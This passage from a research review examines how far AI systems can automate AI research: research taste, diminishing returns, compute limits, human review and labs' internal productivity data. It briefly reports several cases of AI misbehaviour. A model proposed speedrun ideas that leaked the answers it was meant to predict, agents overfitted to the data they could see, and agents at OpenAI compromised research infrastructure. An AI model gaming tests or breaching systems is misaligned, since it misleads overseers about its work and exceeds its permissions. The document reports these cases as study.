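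During development, the model also several times produced ideas for the speedrun that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this. They did not check whether the successful ideas still work at larger sizes, which a laboratory would most want to know.

### Learning from what other researchers value

Citation counts are easy to collect. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, based on Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also did well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended,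 and on predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review scores.

To check that the model wasn't just recognising famous authors or popular subjects, Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same professor and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still added 8 to 12 percentage points. However, an abstract usually states the main results, so the model was judging finished work, whereas choosing a project means judging it before there are any results.

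They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. For each paper, the model wrote a group of G follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. The reward for idea i was the share of the others that it beat:

rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge preferred idea i to idea j and 0 if not. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original model about 80% of the time. Nobody ran any of the ideas. The result shows that the model learned to please judges that work from summaries.

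Fan and colleagues tried to use later evidence without letting the model depend on it. Their teacher model sees how a project turned out, finds proposals that a student model misjudged, and rewrites the student's scoring guide. The student sees only the proposal. If it rated a proposal as highly novel based on the proposal's own claim, the teacher can add a rule that requires evidence of novelty. A separate check rejects rules that give away the outcome. With one of the models they tested, the procedure raised agreement with the reference choices from 57% to 67%. Without the later evidence, it reached only 53%. But the reference choices also came from language models, so the gain is only weak evidence that the student can pick projects that succeed.

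Fitting the system to each of the seven researchers raised its score only from 0.680 to 0.693. With 15 choices per researcher to learn from and ten to test on, the study was too small to show whether individual taste is hard to learn or just needs more data.

### Experience from one task to the next

People acquire much of their taste by working on one project after another. The most direct test of whether agents do the same is Qin and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without a history. The agents with a history led early, but that lead mostly disappeared by the deadline. Only one of the five agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearly finished with better solutions when it kept its history. It gained 7.6 points, while the others ranged from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.4.

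Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner. With a history, Kimi K3 produced one about nine minutes earlier, within a 30-minute limit. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent with a history improved faster than one without.

They also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Agents wrote cards summarising what they had learned, and new agents received cards from related tasks, from unrelated tasks, or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards helped the final result about as much as the related ones. Some lessons did harm. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model. In others, agents replaced a reliable solution with one that looked better only on the data they could see, which is a failure to judge whether a result is believable.

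These were short tasks with a clear score, in series of only three to five, so the agents had little chance to develop the kind of judgement that takes years to build. Their weights also stayed fixed. A company could instead train its next model on records of many projects, including the failures that are never published.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Companies already have records of how their researchers work. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its staff had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken the work off course for a while. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It chose the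 suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

These figures don't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where it already knew the person's choice could have been better. Even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

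How the model would do overall depends on how common detours are. If they make up a share d of all decisions and the rest are like the strong moments, its overall win rate is

0.64·d + 0.20·(1 − d)

This exceeds 50% only if d is greater than 68%, and experienced researchers are unlikely to be wrong that often. Most real decisions probably lie between the two sets, so this is only a rough guide.

The judge also knew that the person's step had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. On the strong moments, knowing the outcome favours the person. Hindsight therefore probably widens the gap between the two figures, and both true figures may be less extreme. The second set does show that the judge wasn't simply choosing whatever Claude had written.

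The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the moments and the method stayed the same. It amounts to only about 17 more wins out of 129, but it points to real improvement in choosing the next step. The test did not measure skill at choosing the problem, since a person had already chosen it in every session.

### How much taste progress needs

AI systems that remain poor at choosing problems might still speed up AI research a great deal. People disagree about this because they disagree about where progress comes from. On one view, progress depends mainly on choosing the right problems, so a system that chooses poorly is a capable assistant but cannot drive progress by itself.

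Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues the opposite in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Clark therefore thinks fairly uncreative AI systems could still advance AI, though more slowly than systems with original ideas. Anthropic makes the same argument in *When AI builds itself*, but Clark co-wrote that essay, so it is not independent support.

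Anthropic adds that even without good taste of its own, Claude lets each person direct far more work. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and people do it no faster than before, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of up to 20 times, and at 9% up to 11 times. So large gains are possible while people keep making these decisions. But someone who directs 20 times as much work has a twentieth of the time for each decision, and the decisions may get worse. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

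Counting how often big ideas appear doesn't measure how much they contribute. If a few of them account for much of the improvement in AI, as Clark's own example of the transformer suggests they might, then small steps could be most of the work and still produce a minority of the progress. Small steps also need some judgement. Si and colleagues' model was working on this kind of incremental problem when it settled on two safe ideas.

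The evidence supports Clark's argument best where a clear score can replace judgement, as it can for making training faster. The evidence is much weaker for deciding what to measure. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test somewhat supports this, but the *TASTE* result shows that a strong model could still be far behind experienced researchers in August 2026.

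### What the mathematical proofs show about originality

Clark wrote in the spring of 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. In one of the best examples available then, mathematicians ran a Gemini model on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the team considered one of them mildly interesting.

Much stronger results came in the autumn. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Computers have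 checked the proofs of both results.

These proofs make it hard to claim that AI systems can only recombine routine steps, since specialists had tried for decades to find such arguments. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear evidence of originality, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. That dispute doesn't affect the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

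Finding a proof still uses only some of the skills of research taste. Agents have to choose promising steps and give up on bad ones, though with 10,000 of them working at once, many can be wrong without the search failing. But people chose the problems long ago and agreed that they were important. A proof checker also determines whether the answer is right, so the agents don't need to judge how far to trust a result. Clark acknowledged that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI.

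Improving a language model is different because no program can verify in advance that an idea will work in a large training run. Researchers have to test it at one size after another, which takes compute they could have used for another idea.

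## Limits from compute, diminishing returns and human review

In 2024, when most AI tools for researchers were still coding assistants, two groups interviewed AI researchers about how automation might change their work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives the full results of Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers and engineers, who described forming hypotheses quickly and implementing them slowly. One estimated that debugging, meaning everything after the code first fails, took about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month programming and testing variants of one network component. Those who trained large models also had to schedule jobs on shared machines and investigate hardware faults, tasks that those running small experiments barely mentioned.

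Their forecasts for the next five years ranged from slightly better assistants to agents that carry out whole experiments from a written description. The more optimistic forecasts have proved closer. Three of the eight thought compute might still limit the use of agents, because agents need it too and a laboratory might prefer to use it for experiments or larger models. Agents have since received a larger share. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the increase doesn't show how much compute agents now use.

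Compute mattered much more in the second set of interviews, because the interviewers ruled out any shortage of labour. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gave it 900 times as much thinking. The company would have enough compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

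The five researchers guessed that progress would then be 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said experiments already had to wait for machines. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2 means that about half of the work, measured in time, stays at its old speed, and a speed-up of 20 means that about 5% does. All five stressed how unsure they were. They came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

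### A model of diminishing returns

A company with 900 times the labour would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples, removing duplicate text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

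Economists set this effect against the extra labour that better AI supplies. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed, so research effort rises in step with A. Then

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(a−b)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures the return to effort, so doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. It is usually below 1, because people or agents working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same effort, doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^b.

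Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. If a is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 100 days, two values of b give very different results:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one doubling to the next | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Fifth doubling | 76 days | 152 days |
| Tenth doubling | 54 days | 255 days |

In the first case, the doubling times never add up to more than about 1,490 days, so the model reaches infinity after about four years, much as Solomonoff's did. In the second case, A keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so showing that they do doesn't rule out an acceleration.

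Which of the two outcomes occurs depends only on the ratio r = a/b, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The ratio is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from history, even though people, rather than AI systems, did the work. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. For algorithms in general, the typical improvement was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. The other estimates come from Epoch AI.

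| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. The estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training and most new capabilities. Including either might double r, so they arrived at a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers' computers were also getting faster during this period, which may explain some of the progress. For a future with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance that software progress would then accelerate by itself at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all of the research and nobody steps in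 to slow it down.

The data behind these estimates are weak. The image recognition estimate matters most because it is the closest to today's AI, and it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which misses any change in how good the researchers were. It also tracks the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends more directly on the compute needed to run one. Two corrections that could each double r matter almost as much as the choice of field. r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do.

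Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to the yearly gain of leading AI systems at the time, including gains from better and more expensive hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses newer data and finds a ratio very close to the boundary of 1. The work an AI system can do with a given amount of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The share of research tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. The ratio for this second condition is 3.45, but its interval also includes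 1. Both conditions must hold, because if AI learned more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same computers over more work.

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. This figure mostly reflects disagreement among published estimates, so the paper cautions against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model. The model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute for their experiments, which Forethought's interviewees thought would be the main limit.

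The loop does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require research to become about 15% more productive with each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score for a model's general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the required gain over that range is more than ninefold. Anthropic's staff estimate that their productivity gain from AI is about fourfold, or about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gap is likely to be larger.

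However, the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. The formula behind it is

required gain per point = 1/(6.5·r)

where 6.5 comes from how the index responds to compute. If r were 2, the threshold would be under 8% and the loop would already be past it. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. So the comparison of 9% with 15% can't settle the matter while r is this uncertain. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since early language models hardly helped researchers at all.

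### Whether labour can replace compute

How much labour can achieve without more compute depends on how easily one can take the place of the other. A researcher with little compute can think longer about which experiment to run, but at some point has to run it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs gives:

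F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the one from Kwa's uplift formula, applied here to compute and labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer input limits the result.

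With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

If K and L are both 1, F is 1. As L grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to nothing and F approaches 2. Unlimited labour can at most double the output. Other values of σ give very different answers:

| Labour, with compute unchanged | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
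| 900 times as much | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

Forethought's interviewees expected 900 times the labour to make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If progress is proportional to output, and labour and compute have equal weights in the production function, that range corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and a little over 0.9. Even the most optimistic guess therefore implies that labour and compute are complements, since σ is below 1.

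If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops adding much research effort, so better software no longer speeds up research by supplying more labour. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced the same acceleration without AI.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

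ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/c)

where w is the wage and c is the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

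The two estimates differ because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need a hundred times as much, a full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee over the period. The first estimate uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so the purchases suggest that companies could easily substitute compute for labor. The second uses the price of a full-size experiment. Companies kept paying that price even as it rose faster than wages, which suggests they had no good alternative.

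Neither number is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the compute for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The method uses only changes, so getting the level wrong would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. In the second version, a constant ratio also means the number of full-size experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

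There is some reason to distrust the higher figure more. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The higher figure also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, although this one moved the estimate from above 1 to below 1.

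All these models hold hardware fixed to test whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of compute would therefore slow the loop toward the pace of chip production rather than stop it.

### Why small experiments can mislead

The disagreement over σ is largely about whether researchers need experiments close to full size. If small experiments were good enough, a laboratory could run thousands of them on its existing machines. Researchers already test most ideas on small models first, but one of Forethought's interviewees warned that some techniques work only on larger models. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, which helped turn GPT-3 and GPT-4 into useful assistants, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

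A sensible test can reject the better method. Suppose an old method's error falls as 4·C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used, and a new method's error falls as 4.4·C^(−0.06).

| Compute, in multiples of the smallest test | Error of old method | Error of new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

The new method is worse until the experiment is about 14,000 times the size of the smallest test. A researcher who tried only the smallest size would drop it. One who tried the first two sizes would see the gap shrink from 10% to under 3%, and might guess that the new method would eventually do better. Real results are noisier, and a single bad run could hide the trend.

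Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is good evidence that researchers can forecast how one method will behave at larger scale. Predicting which of two methods will do better at that scale is harder, because the difference between them may be smaller than the error in either forecast.

There is also evidence that much of the progress in algorithms depends on size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that better pre-training methods saved a factor of 1.5 in compute each year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. To show what this could mean, the paper gives an extreme case in which capability is

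C = min(A, T)·T

where C now stands for capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 20 adds nothing until T grows as well. In such a world, a burst of clever research on fixed computers would soon stop paying off.

But the pattern may have a less worrying cause. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at larger sizes. With fixed compute, they would look for different ones. Eth and Davidson also see a risk in fixed compute, because researchers would no longer gain access to new sizes at which nobody had yet found the easy ideas, as they did with each jump in computing power.

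### Waiting for training runs

Some improvements take effect only when a laboratory trains a new model, and the longest phase of training can take months. Thousands of agents may find better methods in the meantime, but they won't get smarter until the next model is ready.

Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten its next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still have the equivalent of ten times the compute. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Ten runs then take about 13 months, and the total stays under 20 months however many runs follow. If each run takes 75% as long as the one before, the total stays under eight months.

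The calculation is correct, but it relies on runs eventually becoming almost instantaneous, and people would still need time to test each model before giving it work. A laboratory that uses part of its gain to shorten runs also has less left to improve the next model, so r has to be high enough to allow both. Eth and Davidson, using a simple model by Davidson, estimate that retraining would make the period from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, which would delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

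Changes to scaffolds, prompts and short fine-tuning runs avoid most of the wait and need little compute. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a shortage of skilled people limited fine-tuning more than a shortage of machines did. It is uncertain how much improvement such changes can bring. AIDE²'s improved scaffold helped a cheap model a great deal but did not measurably improve a stronger model's results in machine-learning competitions.

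### Getting more from the same compute

Abundant labour could also make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could check a design for mistakes before running it, watch every run, and stop it once the answer is clear. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the gain would be significant if "bugs" included confused questions, which a researcher sees made no sense only after running the experiment. Another suggested that a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing more experiments like those would help a lot.

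Others expected AI to save little compute by choosing better experiments and catching bugs. One argued that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Laboratories also manage their largest runs carefully and remove most bugs at small sizes first, so the savings would be greatest on small experiments, which use the least compute.

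Wen and colleagues trained a system to predict research results, and its accuracy gives a rough idea of the current benefit of better selection. The system picked the better of two unpublished ideas 64% of the time, so a laboratory using it would test the better idea 28% more often than if it chose at random. This gain is useful but small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour.

More efficient code also reduces the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that every researcher could run experiments that train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies a limit. If a new method halves the compute for every training run, a laboratory will probably use the saving to build a better flagship model, and a test at the new full size will need as much compute as before. The savings help most with questions that researchers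 can test on a model of fixed size, such as whether a new kernel is faster.

Some improvements have a ceiling. If a kernel already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, further research can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test, and progress then slows as the other parts come to make up most of the cost.

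### Checking the work

Agents can produce results faster than people can decide whether to trust them. Four of the eight researchers in Owen's interviews raised the problem of reliability, and all four said someone would have to inspect an unreliable system's work. One described an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports that the method failed. The method may be bad, or the agent may have made a coding mistake, and the researcher can't tell which without checking the agent's work.

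Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking an agent's version takes c hours, and the agent gets it right with probability p. If the check always finds the mistakes and the person then does the failed tasks by hand, the average time per task is

c + (1 − p)·h

If a task takes a person four hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent is wrong, then an agent that is right half the time reduces the average human time to 3 hours. One that is right 90% of the time reduces it to 1.4 hours. Even a perfect agent's work would take an hour to check, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of four. If checking takes three hours, the agent must be right in more than 75% of cases to save time. Once agents are almost always right, only faster or less frequent checks can save much more time.

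Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. By the company's own count, its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At the same reading speed, an hour of daily review would become eight, so the company has to let people read less of the code or find another way to check it. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed changes go through with little human interaction, according to *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

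Other models can do some of the reviewing. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But reviewing also helps researchers understand the work, which a second model can't easily do for them, so a laboratory that skips human review may later lose some of the time it saves. Two of Owen's interviewees said that researchers need to know the details of an experiment's code to understand its results and think of the next hypothesis. One was sceptical of automating the coding at all, because researchers go back to the decisions they made while writing the code when something looks wrong.

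Automatic checks avoid the wait for a person, but they took up most of the effort of the self-improving agents in *The RSI Tax*. If thinking of changes and writing them had taken no effort, the total would have fallen by only 6% to 25%. A model that proposes changes faster would therefore hardly speed up these loops. Huxiu reports that the simple agent that kept notes on its failures used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

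Some of this checking may be unnecessary, since ELITE nearly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine without using task scores during its search. But as Huxiu points out, ELITE's developers still had to test the final agent on outside tasks to see whether it had improved.

Checks that take little compute can also push a loop in the wrong direction, because an agent that keeps adjusting itself to one set of tests may learn the quirks of those tests. RRSI, a method from September 2026, is designed to prevent this by limiting how much the agent may change at once. It also rejects changes that seem to exploit a particular test and removes those that add too little for the resources they use. Compared with the same kind of search without these limits, RRSI scored up to 6.0 percentage points higher on the tasks used for improvement and up to 4.3 points higher on tests of other kinds, while using about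 30% fewer tokens.

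## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

AI companies hold the records that could show whether AI already speeds up AI research. Three of them published some of these records between June and October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI described large changes in how their researchers work, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

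Accounts of how much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories are hard to compare because some are based on the amount of code or hours of agent work, some on staff self-reports, and others on how fast models' test scores rise. A company can write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster.

### OpenAI's records of agent use

OpenAI based its September 2026 announcement of a research intern on its own measurements. It also published data on how its research staff used agents during the year. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

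In January the typical researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and each researcher in the heaviest-using tenth exceeded $7,000. For comparison, METR paid the programmers in its 2025 trial $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much researchers delegate, but it is a poor measure of how much they gain. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds as much running time as one that spends the night on a hard bug, and work that a person later throws away counts too. The ratio can also understate the gain, because an agent can write in an hour what takes a person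 much longer.

In January, researchers mostly delegated writing code for research and infrastructure. Coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs have all grown since then, but planning is still a minimal share of what agents produce. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main internal technical support channel. This evidence is modest, but it is harder to inflate than survey answers because people weren't thinking about productivity statistics when they stopped asking for help.

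Agents still needed human help. OpenAI used another agent to sort researchers' sessions by difficulty and outcome, leaving out those with an uncertain result. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of work, so this figure can't be converted into hours saved.

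In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's available compute had also grown a great deal, and more compute allows more experiments whether or not researchers use agents.

Safety restrictions at OpenAI provided some evidence about whether compute or labour limits research more. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August it put further restrictions on its strongest class of model. Within a week, compute for reinforcement learning fell by 59% for this class and rose by 17% for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the restricted class had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about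 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if compute limits their work more than labour does.

OpenAI gave no figure for the overall speed-up. It thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects the overall pace to rise less than these measures do.

### Anthropic's code and surveys

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that other programs generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

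The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to speed, since an engineer who dictated every line to an agent would raise that share to 100% without saving any time. Code per person is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

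In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The wording sensibly excluded extra work that people take on only when AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

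Others doubted the claim more strongly. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

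An earlier Anthropic survey received similar criticism. Anthropic used it in a February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, and in May METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Anthropic's other measure is how often Claude finishes a task without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the cause to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. However, another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and the tasks change as people learn what to delegate.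 The 76% is also not comparable with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in.

### What eight times the code implies

Kwa's note for METR tried to work out the uplift from the amount of code, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The attraction of this approach is that nobody has to guess how much faster coding has become. Kwa's formula for uplift, U, already describes how researchers would divide their time if coding became g times faster. It follows that the amount of code they write grows by a factor of

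R = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where σ again measures how readily coding can replace other work. If σ is 1, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding as before, and code grows exactly as much as coding speed does. With a higher σ they shift time into coding, and with a lower one they shift time out of it. Setting R to 8 and solving this together with the uplift formula gives the following values of U:

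| Share of time spent coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The uplift depends mainly on the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. It hardly depends on σ, even though σ made an enormous difference when the starting point was a known coding speed, because when σ is low, coding speed has to rise much more to produce the same amount of code. At a 30% share, coding would have to be 36 times faster if σ is 0.5, but less than 4 times faster if σ is 2. Kwa found an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone in every model in the note, and by this calculation that requires a share of a little over a third.

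The weak point is the assumption that 8 times as much code does 8 times as much work. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is 4 times. With a σ of 1, the uplift then falls from 2.8 to 2 for a 50% share, and to 1.5 for a 30% share. Engineers may also merge code of little value because it takes them almost no effort, contrary to the model's assumption that they spend their time as well as possible.

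### From faster researchers to faster progress

A laboratory's progress depends on compute as well as people, so when AI speeds up its researchers, progress will normally speed up by less. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's production function to give a rough estimate of the difference. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight, that compute stays fixed, and that progress is proportional to research effort. Here σ describes how well labour can replace compute.

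| Uplift of each researcher | Speed-up of progress if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up of progress if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 1.8 | 3.5 |

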